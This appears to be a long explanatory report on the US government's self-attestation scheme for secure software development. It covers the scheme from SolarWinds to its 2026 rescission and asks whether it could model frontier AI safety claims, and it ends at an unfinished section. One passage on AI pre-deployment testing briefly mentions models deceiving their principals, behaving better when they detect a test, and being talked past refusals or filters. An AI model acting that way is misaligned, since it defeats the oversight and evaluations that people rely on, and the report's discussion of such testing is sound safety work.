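# Can self-attestation of secure software development serve as a model for frontier AI safety claims?

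## How the US government came to rely on software suppliers' own word

Self-attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets stated requirements, with no outside check. From September 2022 to January 2026, US government policy allowed federal agencies to use a company's software only if the company signed such a statement about how it built the software, with some exceptions. Such an arrangement has five parts: a claim, a signature, evidence for the claim, a check of that evidence, and a penalty if the claim is false, but the software scheme mostly lacked the check.

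Similarly, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish statements about the safety tests they ran before releasing a model, but outsiders can seldom see the tests. Whether the software scheme is a good pattern for such statements depends on how each of its five parts works, and the scheme's history makes those parts easier to understand.

### The SolarWinds intrusion

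SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software for managing computer networks. Many federal agencies relied on its Orion products to monitor their own systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave an early account of the attack on the company in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network and first put test code into Orion as a dry run. From February 2020 it planted a back door, a program that gives an intruder remote access to an infected computer, in a file that went out to customers with Orion's ordinary updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received it. The attackers chose a much smaller group of them to spy on, including federal agencies. GAO at first dated the break-in to September 2019.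 Its later report, *Cybersecurity* (2022), put the start as early as January 2019, based on a statement by SolarWinds' chief executive.

Nobody raised the alarm until November 2020, when the security firm FireEye found intruders in its own systems. It is still partly unclear what the attackers took. Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought* relays Bloomberg's reporting on an inspector general's review at the Treasury, according to which attackers took over the top administrator account for the department's SolarWinds software in July 2020. They used it to alter an application, which may have opened every treasury.gov e-mail address to them. They lost that access in October, when the Treasury changed something in its systems, apparently by accident.

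The customers had only installed an update from a supplier they trusted. The weak point was the system SolarWinds used to build its software, which customers could not inspect. SolarWinds did not know that the system had been compromised either. If an agency had asked the company in the spring of 2020 whether Orion was free of malicious code, it would have honestly but wrongly said yes.

### From the executive order to the form

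President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), cited recent attacks on SolarWinds, Microsoft's Exchange e-mail servers and the Colonial Pipeline. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), held the same day, one official said that buyers could not tell secure software from insecure software, so nobody could choose to pay a little more for the better product. The government planned to use its own purchasing to change that. The official compared the plan to the letter grades for cleanliness that New York restaurants post in their windows. The comparison looks odd in hindsight, because city inspectors award those grades, whereas the software scheme ended up relying on suppliers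 to vouch for themselves.

That outcome was not obvious from the order. Section 4(e) of *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to issue guidance on practices that make software supply chains safer. Most of the section's ten items are things a careful developer does, such as keeping the systems that build the software separate from everything else, requiring more than a password to log in, scanning for known weaknesses before each release, and tracking where every piece of code came from. Three items deal with evidence for the purchaser, including a "software bill of materials", a list of a product's components. The ninth item reads in full, "attesting to conformity with secure software development practices". It does not specify who must attest. A later clause, 4(n), refers to future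 contracts that would require suppliers to attest, but section 4(e) neither requires an outside check nor rules one out.

In February 2022, NIST revised its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of recommended practices, to cover everything in section 4(e) of Executive Order 14028. It also wrote a companion document for the agencies buying software, *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022), in which it advised them to accept the supplier's own attestation unless they judged that the risk required more. NIST thought the attestation should also cover a company's habitual processes, since these are usually more informative than how it made one particular release.

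*NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order*, a 2022 article in the trade publication Washington Technology, attributed NIST's suggestion partly to worries about cost and intellectual property. That is roughly right, but the guidance itself raised those worries about narrower points. NIST's general argument was that more critical products should get more rigorous checks. It cited trade secrets, and the expertise an agency would need, as reasons not to ask for raw artifacts, which are records, such as build logs or scan results, that show whether a practice was followed. On cost, it warned that agencies wanting to see more might pay more. Washington Technology also noted that the Defense Department, by contrast, had found its contractors' self-attestations unreliable and started a certification programme with independent assessors.

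NIST could only advise, but the executive order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, to issue binding requirements. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), the OMB memorandum known as M-22-18, required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a supplier before using its software. Self-attestation was the minimum. An agency could also ask for artifacts, or require an assessment by an outside body if the product was critical enough. A supplier could offer such an assessment in place of its own statement. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could still supply software if it named the gaps, explained how it was managing the risk in the meantime and produced a plan to close them. Agencies had 270 days to collect statements for critical software and a year for the rest.

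On 9 June 2023, two days before the first deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023), numbered M-23-16, moved both deadlines to three and six months after OMB's approval of a standard form, which was not yet final. The update also narrowed the requirement to makers of finished products, leaving out the makers of the components inside them. It exempted free software such as web browsers because people who pay nothing have no chance to negotiate with the producer, so an agency could not expect to get a signature. The update was stricter about agencies that accepted a supplier's plan in place of a full statement, which now also had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software.

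The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the form, known as the Common Form, on 11 March 2024, according to the agency's page for the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*. It gave all suppliers and agencies the same text, with a short list of practices from the SSDF and a signature line for the chief executive or someone with authority to bind the company. CISA also opened an online repository where suppliers could file it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Software De-Simplified* (2026), called the form one of the few standard cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all federal agencies. On 23 January 2026 a new OMB director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and let each agency choose whether to use the form.

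### Attestation, verification and independence

The executive order did not define "attestation", so NIST borrowed a definition from ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines terms for checking whether things meet requirements. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction published by NIST, someone first examines the product or process by testing, inspection or audit, then someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, and only then does anyone issue a statement. A supplier that signs honestly has completed all three steps itself, but the reader of its statement sees only the last one.

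The standard vocabulary sorts assessments by who carries them out:

- **First party:** the supplier assesses its own product. A shirt maker that prints "100% cotton" on the label is doing this.
- **Second party:** the buyer or user does it. A restaurant cook who opens the crate and looks at the fish before accepting the delivery is a second party.
- **Third party:** a body independent of both does it. The blue ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator is an example that Carnahan and Phelps give, since the US programme behind it relies on independent certifiers.

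Self-attestation is a first-party statement, also called a supplier's declaration of conformity. "Certification" properly means a third party's statement, though people use the word loosely.

From here on, verification means checking a statement against the evidence for it. A second party can do this. For example, a federal agency with enough skilled staff could have gone through a supplier's build logs, which M-22-18 allowed it to request. Verification is *independent* only if the checker did not make the statement, does not benefit if others believe it, and has access to the underlying evidence.

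Independence is harder to define. An older NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, describes the third party as having no interest in the dealings between the other two. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes it as a body "not under the control or influence of either the buyer or the seller". The same rule counts work that somebody else does on the supplier's behalf as the supplier's own, so an outside laboratory is not automatically a third party. Its status depends on who controls it and what happens to it if it reports bad news. Carnahan and Phelps add that the worth of any assessment also depends on the assessor's competence and on whether the standard covers the right things. In their example, if the worry is that a coffee pot could cause an electric shock, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to address it, however impartial the assessor.

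### Safety testing before an AI model's release

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single out these companies mostly do so by the computing power they use. Pre-deployment safety testing checks whether a model is dangerous and whether the company's protections work before the model is released. Some tests measure abilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could break into computer networks without human help. Testers use sets of expert questions, long practical tasks on a simulated network, or comparisons of how people manage a task with and without the model. Other tests look for tendencies, such as deceiving the people the model works for or behaving better when it detects a test. Testers also check safeguards by trying to talk the model past its refusals or slip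 a request through its filters. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, or that nobody gave it the right tools and enough attempts. Someone in the company then has to judge whether the results are good enough for release.

The public usually gets a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, gives a sense of the information behind one. It sets out four levels of assurance. For the lowest, assessors would spend a few weeks with several versions of a model and some non-public information about it. For the second, they would need at least months. They would want samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the company divided up its computing power, and its unredacted safety cases (written arguments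 that a system is safe enough). They would also need to be able to switch off the model's protections and interview staff.

As a large customer, the government had some leverage over the suppliers who signed the software form, because it could ask for more or stop using the product. Most people with a stake in whether an AI model is safe either buy nothing from the company or, like the web browser's user, have no chance to negotiate. They have only the company's statement and whatever reasons there are to trust it. If a lab signed a similar form about its safety tests and nobody checked it, what would a reader be justified in believing?

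## What a software producer signs

In version 1.0 of the Common Form, the final text in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions*, the signer declares on a company's behalf that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of four numbered practices in developing its software. The rest of the form identifies the company, the products and a contact person.

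### The four practices

Clause 1 covers the systems on which a company writes and builds its software, the part of SolarWinds that the attackers got into. Clauses 2 and 3 cover where code comes from, and clause 4 covers searching for flaws.

| Clause | What the company declares | Words that leave room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | It separates and protects each environment (set of systems) in which it develops and builds software | None |
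| 1(b) | It logs, monitors and audits trust relationships, the standing permissions that let people and machines into those environments | "regularly" |
| 1(c) | It enforces multi-factor authentication (more than a password to log in) and conditional access, which can depend on the user's device or location | "in a manner that minimizes security risk" |
| 1(d) | It documents and limits risky software inside those environments | "consistent and reasonable steps", "undue risk" |
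| 1(e) | It encrypts sensitive data, such as passwords | "to the extent practicable and based on risk" |
| 1(f) | It monitors continuously for attacks and responds to incidents | "as necessary" |
| 2 | It uses automated tools or similar processes to keep its own code and other companies' components trustworthy | "good-faith effort" |
| 3 | It keeps provenance, meaning records of where its code and components came from | "to the greatest extent feasible" |
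| 4 | It uses automated tools to check for vulnerabilities | "or comparable processes" |
| 4(a) | It runs these checks continually and before each release | None |
| 4(b) | It has a policy or process for dealing with the vulnerabilities it finds before release | None |
| 4(c) | It lets outsiders report flaws, and deals with their reports | "in a timely fashion" |

Multi-factor authentication is the easiest of these to test. An inspector could list every account that can change code or start a build and check whether any of them requires only a password. Clause 4(a) is nearly as easy to test, because scans and releases both leave dated records. Clause 1(a) also has no qualifier, but separation comes in degrees and the form sets no threshold. Two servers can be on different networks and still share an administrator's password. Clause 4(b) is easy to confirm but gives a buyer little information,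 since the company only needs to have a policy. A policy that lets engineers ship software with known minor flaws would probably qualify.

Clause 2 is harder to disprove because the company attests only to a "good-faith effort." One unprotected account is enough to show that a company does not enforce multi-factor authentication everywhere. To show that it made no good-faith effort, an inspector would need evidence of what its staff tried to do, not just a bad result. Clause 3 is worded more strictly, but the company judges for itself what is feasible. The form also does not define "provenance," so two suppliers could keep very different records and both sign.

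The qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" applies to every item on the list, including multi-factor authentication. If an account lacks that protection and the signer doesn't know, the statement is still true. The wording would be the same whether the signer asked hard questions or hardly any.

An appendix matches each clause to tasks in the SSDF, the NIST catalogue behind the form. The six parts of clause 1 draw on only four tasks, while clause 4 alone draws on nineteen. The form is therefore most detailed about the kind of weakness that let attackers into Orion, and brief about nearly everything else. *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM)* (Williams, Migues and colleagues, 2025) compares ten sets of rules and recommendations for software supply chains. Its text and table count the tasks differently, but by either count the form covers only about seven in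 ten SSDF tasks. Williams and colleagues think even the full SSDF is not enough, because its tasks are mostly for developers and security staff, and a secure supply chain also depends on managers and IT departments.

### Who signs, and for which software

The chief executive can sign or leave it to a designee, who must be an employee. Either of them can bind the company, so it cannot easily dismiss the statement later as one engineer's opinion. But the chief executive of a large company is unlikely to know how its build servers are set up, and will sign on the strength of what other people report. (If the supplier attaches an outside assessment instead, nobody at the company has to sign.)

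The signer chooses whether the statement covers the whole company, one product, or a list of products or versions. In a 2022 memorandum, Young preferred broad statements covering everything unclassified that a company sold to agencies, so that many buyers could use the same one. A company-wide statement is riskier to sign, because one careless team can make it untrue. It is also less useful to an agency that wants to know about a particular product, since the people who prepared the statement may have barely looked at that product.

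The requirement applied to software that a company developed after 14 September 2022, to older software that had since gone through a major version change, and to anything its maker updates continuously, such as an online service. Four categories are exempt:

- software that federal agencies develop themselves
- open-source software that an agency obtains directly and free of charge
- other software that is free and publicly available
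- third-party components inside a finished product.

Young's 2023 update did not exempt free trials of paid products from attestation. It treated software written by a contractor as an agency's own only if the agency could ensure secure practices from design through maintenance.

The exemption for components matters most, because a product can consist largely of other people's code. Young reasoned that the maker of the finished product is best placed to secure it, and that the maker's promises about supply chains and provenance already require it to manage the components. A note on the form accordingly limits the attestation to practices "for code developed by the producer". Nobody has to declare how the components were built, although the producer does declare how it handles them.

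### After the signature

A footnote makes the statement binding for future versions of a product until the company tells the agencies otherwise. This follows from NIST's preference for statements about a company's usual processes. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* gives the handling of flaws after release as the clearest example, since a company may not yet have had to handle any in its newest version. A statement about usual processes also need not lapse with each new version, and a company that changes an online service every day could hardly sign again each time. The copy in GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation*, the version used by the government's central purchasing agency, carries an expiry date of 31 March 2027, when the government's clearance to use the form runs out. The form sets no expiry date for a signed statement.

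An agency therefore has to take a supplier's silence as a sign that nothing has changed. The supplier promises to notify any agency to which it sent the form "if and when the producer ceases to make consistent use" of the practices, but it has no deadline for doing so. The word "consistent" also leaves some latitude, since a company that skips one scan arguably still scans consistently. The promise does not cover reporting a serious flaw or a break-in. Although "to the best of my knowledge" does not qualify this promise, a company can report only the lapses it notices.

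### How the wording changed

CISA published two drafts before the final form. The first, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (April 2023), drew 110 comments, and a revised draft followed in November.

| | April 2023 draft | November 2023 draft | March 2024 final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive or chief operating officer | Chief executive or a designee who can bind the company |
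| "To the best of my knowledge" | Absent | Present | Present |
| Provenance | Company keeps the records | Company keeps the records | Company keeps them "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Who hears of a lapse | "All impacted agencies" | "All impacted agencies" | Agencies to which the company sent the form |
| Exempt categories | Two | Three | Four |

The final rule on who may sign the form is close to the rule in the first draft. Both drafts required the signatory to be an employee of the company, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *CISA Releases Revised Draft of Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* (2023), but the November draft allowed only the two top executives to sign. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected in *Coalition Submits Comments to CISA on Software Attestation Form* that large suppliers would need many signatures. It also objected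 that a supplier could not notify everyone affected, because one agency may use a product to provide services to another without the supplier's knowledge. CISA met both objections in the final form, as the Coalition later reported. The objection about notice was fair, but an agency that relies on another agency's copy may now never hear of a lapse.

The Coalition had asked for a definition of provenance and a "good-faith effort" standard. It got neither, though the phrase "greatest extent feasible" also softens the requirement. Not all the changes favoured suppliers. For example, the final text added the rule about future versions, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*.

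The softer wording is defensible. A form that demanded complete records for every component would prevent an honest company with one old, undocumented library from signing, but it would not stop a careless one. CISA's forecasts suggest that this was a real problem. In November 2023, when the provenance clause still had no qualifier, CISA expected 16,688 suppliers to file a form and 14,105 to write a plan for fixing practices they could not attest to (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2023). If the second group came from the first, CISA expected about five in six suppliers to fall short somewhere.

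### Three hours and twenty minutes

The form gives an official estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per response, including the time to read the instructions, gather the information and review the result. CISA explained the figure in its April notice, also titled *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). It allowed three hours for a software tester or quality analyst, 20 minutes for the company's chief information security officer and no time for the chief executive. It took the three hours from an existing estimate for contractors' paperwork on telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, and admitted that the match was not exact.

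Nobody could examine a company's build systems from scratch in that time. If a company-wide statement covers fifty products, the estimate allows four minutes per product. The estimate makes sense only if the company already knows the answers and someone just has to collect them.

The Cybersecurity Coalition thought 200 to 1,000 hours per product was more realistic, which is 60 to 300 times as long. Its members had an interest in a high number, but the two figures may well describe different jobs, since filling in a form takes much less time than checking whether every line of it is true. When Vought withdrew the requirement in 2026, he called the processes it imposed "unproven and burdensome". "Burdensome" seems too strong for an afternoon's paperwork, but it would be fair if suppliers were doing the work the Coalition had in mind.

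### A claim about process

The form's stated purpose is to assure the government that software is "securely developed", which is a claim about the company's process. The company does not declare on the form that the product itself is secure. That would be a claim about outcome, such as that no user can open another user's files. The April draft was looser, with a note that had signers attesting to "the secure development of code". CISA rewrote the note to refer only to the listed practices.

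The link between process and outcome comes from the SSDF and is modest. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, write that the practices "should help" companies release software with fewer vulnerabilities. They expect some vulnerabilities to remain and advise companies to find and fix them after release. The framework also leaves the choice of method to the company, so a company can sign whether its scanner is crude or excellent. A draft revision by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, keeps the words "should help". It adds two practices, on improving over time and on delivering reliable updates, which came too late to be included in version 1.0 of the form.

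A large advantage of process claims is that a company can find out whether they are true. Even in the spring of 2020, SolarWinds could have checked which accounts reached its build system without a second login step. By contrast, no company could honestly promise that a large program has no serious flaws. The drawback of process claims is that the buyer has to work out what good development practices imply about the product.

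Tern Records, a fictional supplier, sells case-management software to three agencies. Its build servers are separate from its office network, its engineers log in with hardware keys, and it scans its code every night and before each release. It knows where every component came from and has an address where outsiders can report flaws. In April its head of engineering, who has authority to bind the company, checks all this and signs a form covering the whole company.

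In June a developer adds a feature that lets staff open a case file through a web link containing the case number. The code checks that the user has logged in, but not that the user is allowed to see that case. Anyone with an account can change one digit in the link and read a stranger's file. The scanner misses the flaw because it looks for outdated components and familiar coding mistakes, and has no information about who should see which case. Version 4.3 ships with the flaw, and the April signature covers that version.

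A researcher reports the flaw in September, and Tern fixes it in nine days. Every statement on the form was true in April and stayed true. Because Tern never stopped following the practices, the form never required it to notify the agencies, and its quick repair is evidence that it complies with clause 4(c). A competitor whose product has no such flaw, but whose engineers log in to the build server with only a password, could not truthfully have signed the form.

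## What evidence has accompanied the software signatures

By default, a signed form came with no evidence. Tern's head of engineering checked the login settings, scan logs and component records before signing in April, but the three agencies that buy Tern's software would have received only the form. Young's 2022 memorandum required agencies to keep the signed form unless the supplier had posted it publicly, and let them decide whether to ask for supporting evidence.

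### What an agency could ask for

When inviting bids, an agency could require a software bill of materials if the software was critical or the agency saw some other need for one. It could also ask for other artifacts, such as output from tools that check source code for tampering and known flaws, or for proof that the supplier took part in a programme for receiving vulnerability reports. The agency had to consider using any suitable records that another agency already held. Young gave agencies 180 days to plan training for the staff who would review this material, but OMB set no minimum that an agency had to request.

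These records differ a lot in what they can show. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a bill of materials lets the buyer look up which of its products contain that component. It doesn't show who can log in to the build server. It probably wouldn't have helped with Orion either, since the attackers hid their back door in a file that looked like SolarWinds' own. A dated scan report is better evidence for clause 4(a) of the form, and an export of login settings is better evidence for clause 1(c), but the supplier still chooses which report to send.

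A supplier could replace its signature with an outside assessment against NIST's guidance. The assessor needed the agency's approval or a certification from FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services. The agency received an outsider's findings, but no executive had vouched for them. A supplier had little reason to pay for an assessment when its own signature was enough, unless its executives were nervous about signing or an assessor was already reviewing its cloud service.

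A month after the memorandum, members of a NIST advisory board argued about whether this was enough, as Nextgov reported in *Agencies Shouldn't 'Just Trust' Software Vendors' Security Assurances, IG Warns* (2022). Brett Baker, inspector general of the National Archives, said that "self-assessment isn't enough" and wanted tests of whether a supplier's protections worked. Mitch Herckis of OMB answered that senior people would be signing and he hoped they would take it "relatively seriously". OMB had also wanted to get the promises quickly without driving contractors away.

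Steve Lipner, the board's chair, doubted that outside assessors would do much better. He expected them to produce paperwork, and pointed out that a third party had evaluated SolarWinds before the attack under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of technology products. Nextgov also cited Twitter's former head of security, who had told Congress that assessors working under a Federal Trade Commission settlement process mostly asked the company questions. Both cases suggest that third-party assessment can be too shallow to help, since even an independent assessor can't find an intruder in a build system without examining it.

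Even Lipner, who ran SAFECode, a non-profit set up by large technology companies, wanted audits. He thought too few people had the necessary skill to audit every supplier, so he suggested auditing selected ones. Choosing them at random was "not bad", he said, but the government could do better by following up on past breaches and on researchers' reports that a company's practice did not match its claims.

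### Suppliers that could not sign in full

A supplier with a gap in its practices had to document much more, because it had to give the agency an account of the gap and a plan to close it. From June 2023 the agency had to attach that plan to its request to OMB for more time, according to a footnote in CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024). Neither the supplier nor the agency could publish the documents. Young gave no reason for that rule, but a list of a company's weak points would be useful to attackers.

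An agency could also request a waiver of any requirement in the memorandum. It had to apply at least 30 days before the relevant deadline, with a plan for limiting the risk. OMB's director decided each case after consulting the president's national security adviser, and could grant a waiver only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

Under these rules, suppliers that admitted a problem disclosed far more than suppliers that claimed to have none. Tern's competitor, whose engineers reach the build server with only a password, would have had to describe that weakness, explain how it was protecting the server and give dates for adding a second login step. Its customers would have known more about its build server than Tern's customers knew about Tern's. The competitor would also have had to wait while the agency and OMB considered its case. A company that chose not to examine its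 practices closely could sign "to the best of my knowledge" and finish in an afternoon.

### The repository and the missing totals

CISA opened its online repository for the forms on 18 March 2024, a week after releasing the form itself, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). Suppliers could upload artifacts as well as forms. According to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestations and Artifacts (RSAA) User Guide*, they needed an account with multi-factor authentication, which is also one of the standards on the form.

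The guide describes the site as a repository for all software producers' attestations, but the site did not hold all of them, so a count of its forms would have been too low. The Department of Transportation told suppliers not to use it and to e-mail their forms to the department instead. Suppliers to the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the same department, were to use whatever address that agency had given them.

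No official total of the attestations, artifacts or outside assessments that suppliers filed appears to be public. The government's data catalogue lists the contents of CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* as "non-public". CISA's forecast of how many suppliers would file a form is public, but the actual number is not.

OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) announced new measures of agencies' progress in collecting attestations. Agencies had to report how many of their software products needed an attestation, how many attestations they had collected, and how many extensions and waivers they had requested, with separate figures for critical software. OMB therefore probably has totals of some kind.

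Even if OMB published the agencies' totals, they would be hard to interpret. Agencies count products and attestations separately under CISA's list of questions, although a single company-wide form can cover fifty products. An agency with 500 products and 200 forms might therefore have attestations for all of its products or for fewer than half. The attestation questions also do not cover artifacts, bills of materials or outside assessments, so the returns would not show how often anyone had asked for proof.

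*The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), an advisory from the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG), provides some official evidence. The deadlines for collecting attestations were June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest. In October, department officials told the inspector general's staff that they had no complete software inventory, though M-22-18 had required one by December 2022. They had some attestations but could not say when they would obtain the others.

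The public version of the advisory leaves out the estimated number of software installations and the number of attestations because the department classed them as controlled information. DoD OIG recommended that the department identify the software, collect the forms and ask OMB for an extension, and the department agreed. The review covered the collection of forms at one very large department and did not test whether the forms suppliers submitted were true.

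### The plan to check a sample

CISA had never presented the form as finished. In May 2024, CISA official Shon Lyublanovits described a "crawl, walk, run" approach to introducing it, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024). A plan for systematic checks came in Executive Order 14144, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). President Biden signed it on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office.

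The order concedes that suppliers sometimes "commit to following cybersecurity practices, yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". It concludes that the government needs more assurance that suppliers of critical services do what they attest to. Its scheme had six steps:

1. OMB had 30 days to recommend new contract terms to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's common purchasing rules. Suppliers would have to upload three things to CISA's repository: an attestation that computers could read, "high-level artifacts" to support it, and a list of the civilian agencies that used their software.
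2. The council then had 120 days to review the terms, and the agencies on it were to take steps to write them into the rules.
3. In the meantime, CISA would examine ways of producing, receiving and verifying such attestations, and would publish a common format where appropriate.
4. Within 30 days of the rule change, CISA would set up a programme to check that every attestation was complete. It would also continuously test a sample of the complete ones against the artifacts.
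5. If an attestation was incomplete or the artifacts did not support it, CISA would notify the supplier and the agency, and would consider the supplier's response.
6. CISA would report the results to the National Cyber Director, a White House official, who would publish them with the supplier's name and the software version. The order encouraged the director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

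This would have filled several gaps in the existing scheme. Every supplier would have had to submit some evidence, whether or not its customers asked for it. A supplier could not have known in advance whether CISA would pick its form to check, and a bad result would have been public. The customer lists would also have let CISA identify which other agencies relied on a supplier that failed the check.

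The check might have been fairly shallow. CISA did not write the statements and had nothing to gain from people believing them, so it would have met two of the conditions for independent verification. The order was vague about the third, access to the underlying evidence. It defined artifacts broadly, as computer records or data that people or machines produce, but did not explain what made one "high-level". If Tern's competitor had signed the form anyway and uploaded a written policy requiring two-step login, CISA might have accepted it. An export of the build server's settings would have exposed the false statement, but the order did not give CISA's staff a right to inspect the server.

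The scheme might also have missed the problem that the order describes. A supplier that leaves a known flaw unfixed has not necessarily signed anything false, since clause 4(b) of the form requires only a policy or process for dealing with flaws. CISA could have compared such a supplier's attestation with its artifacts and found that they matched. The order partly recognises this in a later passage, which says that secure development practices are not enough against determined state attackers, and that suppliers must also attend to how they deliver software and to the security of the software itself. It directed NIST to revise its practices accordingly and OMB to add a selection of them to the requirements, but that would have taken well over a year.

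### How the mandate ended

The checks never began. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which rescinded large parts of Biden's order, as Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* reports. The rescinded parts included the instruction to write attestation into the purchasing rules. If OMB had used its full 30 days, the council's 120 days would have run until about 15 June, and CISA's sampling could have followed within a month of the rule change. The order kept some of the technical work, including NIST guidance on putting the SSDF into practice. *Trump's New Cyber Executive Order Preserves Many Cyber Initiatives*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the order as putting technical rigour ahead of new policy.

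For the next seven months, agencies still had to collect signatures under the older memoranda, with no plan to check them. According to Crowell & Moring, many in the industry took the June order as a sign that the administration disliked the form. Vought confirmed that view on 23 January 2026, when he rescinded both memoranda in a new one, M-26-05.

Besides calling the old requirements unproven and burdensome, Vought wrote that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that they had kept agencies from designing checks to suit their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. The hardware complaint is fair, since the form deals only with software. The complaint about agencies' own checks is harder to reconcile with M-22-18, which let any agency ask for artifacts or an outside assessment. He may have meant that staff who spend their time collecting forms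 have less time for other work, which is plausible, but he gave no examples.

The new memorandum still says agencies "should validate provider security", which sounds more demanding than collecting a signature, but it does not prescribe how. Agencies can keep using the Common Form, and can write contracts that entitle them to a current bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, that list should cover the system as it actually runs. Agencies must also keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. In *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), Inside Government Contracts interprets this as leaving in place the earlier inventory duty, which the Defense Department had not met.

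The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), warned companies to expect more uncertainty because an ad hoc approach was replacing a standard one. A supplier to ten agencies may now face ten different sets of requirements, or none. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden official called OMB's decision the administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

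### Whether software became more secure

The memorandum that calls the scheme "unproven" cites no data or study, though the word is reasonable. Young cited none in support of the scheme when she imposed the requirement in 2022. The software section of Biden's 2025 order states that some suppliers left known flaws unfixed, but not how many did so or whether they had signed the form. It is still unknown whether attestation improved anyone's security, and a researcher trying to find out would face several problems.

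The mandate may not have lasted long enough for its effect on attacks to show. Agencies had to have attestation forms for critical software starting in June 2024 and for other software starting in September 2024, so the deadlines had been in force for only about 19 and 16 months when Vought ended the mandate. A company that tightened its build system in response may have prevented an attack that would otherwise have come years later.

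It is also hard to choose what to count. Reported vulnerabilities would be a poor measure, because a company that starts accepting reports from outsiders, as clause 4(c) requires, may hear about more flaws even as its product gets safer. Flaws that attackers have used would be a better measure, but they are much rarer. A researcher would then need a comparison group. Older software that had not gone through a major version change was exempt, but it differs from new software in many other ways. Suppliers were also responding to SolarWinds, their insurers and other customers.

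The most direct evidence may be in the remediation plans. In each plan, a supplier names a practice it was not following and sets out how it would start. If OMB checked a few hundred plans and found that most suppliers had adopted the missing practices on time, that would show that the requirement had changed behaviour, but not that it had prevented break-ins. M-22-18 barred suppliers and agencies from publishing the plans, but it would not stop OMB from publishing the totals.

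### A failed policy or an unfinished one

People who followed the scheme closely disagree about what its history means. According to Cybersecurity Dive, critics said that agencies had applied the requirement haphazardly, even after CISA gave them a common form. The Defense Department's record fits this criticism. On this view, self-attestation failed by its own standards because the government could not reliably collect the paperwork it produced. In January 2025, the White House admitted that some suppliers had not fixed known flaws despite their commitments.

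Its defenders reply that the government withdrew the policy before finishing it. Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Biden administration had meant attestation as a "backstop" to more ambitious efforts that made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that broke its word. James Lewis, a former government official, called its removal "idiocy". The dates partly support them. Executive Order 14144's attestation scheme existed on paper for 141 days, and CISA never validated a sample under it. Because the checks were withdrawn before they started, the policy provides no evidence of how well attestations would have worked with them.

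But this defence explains only the absence of central checks. Agencies had been free to ask for artifacts and outside assessments since September 2022, and they were supposed to have training plans for reviewing them by the following March. They could have asked their most critical suppliers for this evidence without waiting for a new order. Some may have, but the government has published no sign of it. The Defense Department was still trying to list its software, and an agency that does not know what software it runs cannot identify the suppliers whose build logs it should read.

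The critics' case also has a gap, because most of their evidence shows that agencies struggled to collect and use the forms, not that suppliers signed false ones. The public record does not show what share of the signed forms were true, and there is no sign that anyone in government tried to find out.

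## When a supplier's own word is enough, and how accurate it proves

Nobody checked a sample of the signed software forms, so the best evidence on how often such statements are true comes from other fields where people have checked similar statements. Standards bodies also have views on when a buyer can accept the seller's word.

### The conditions for accepting a declaration

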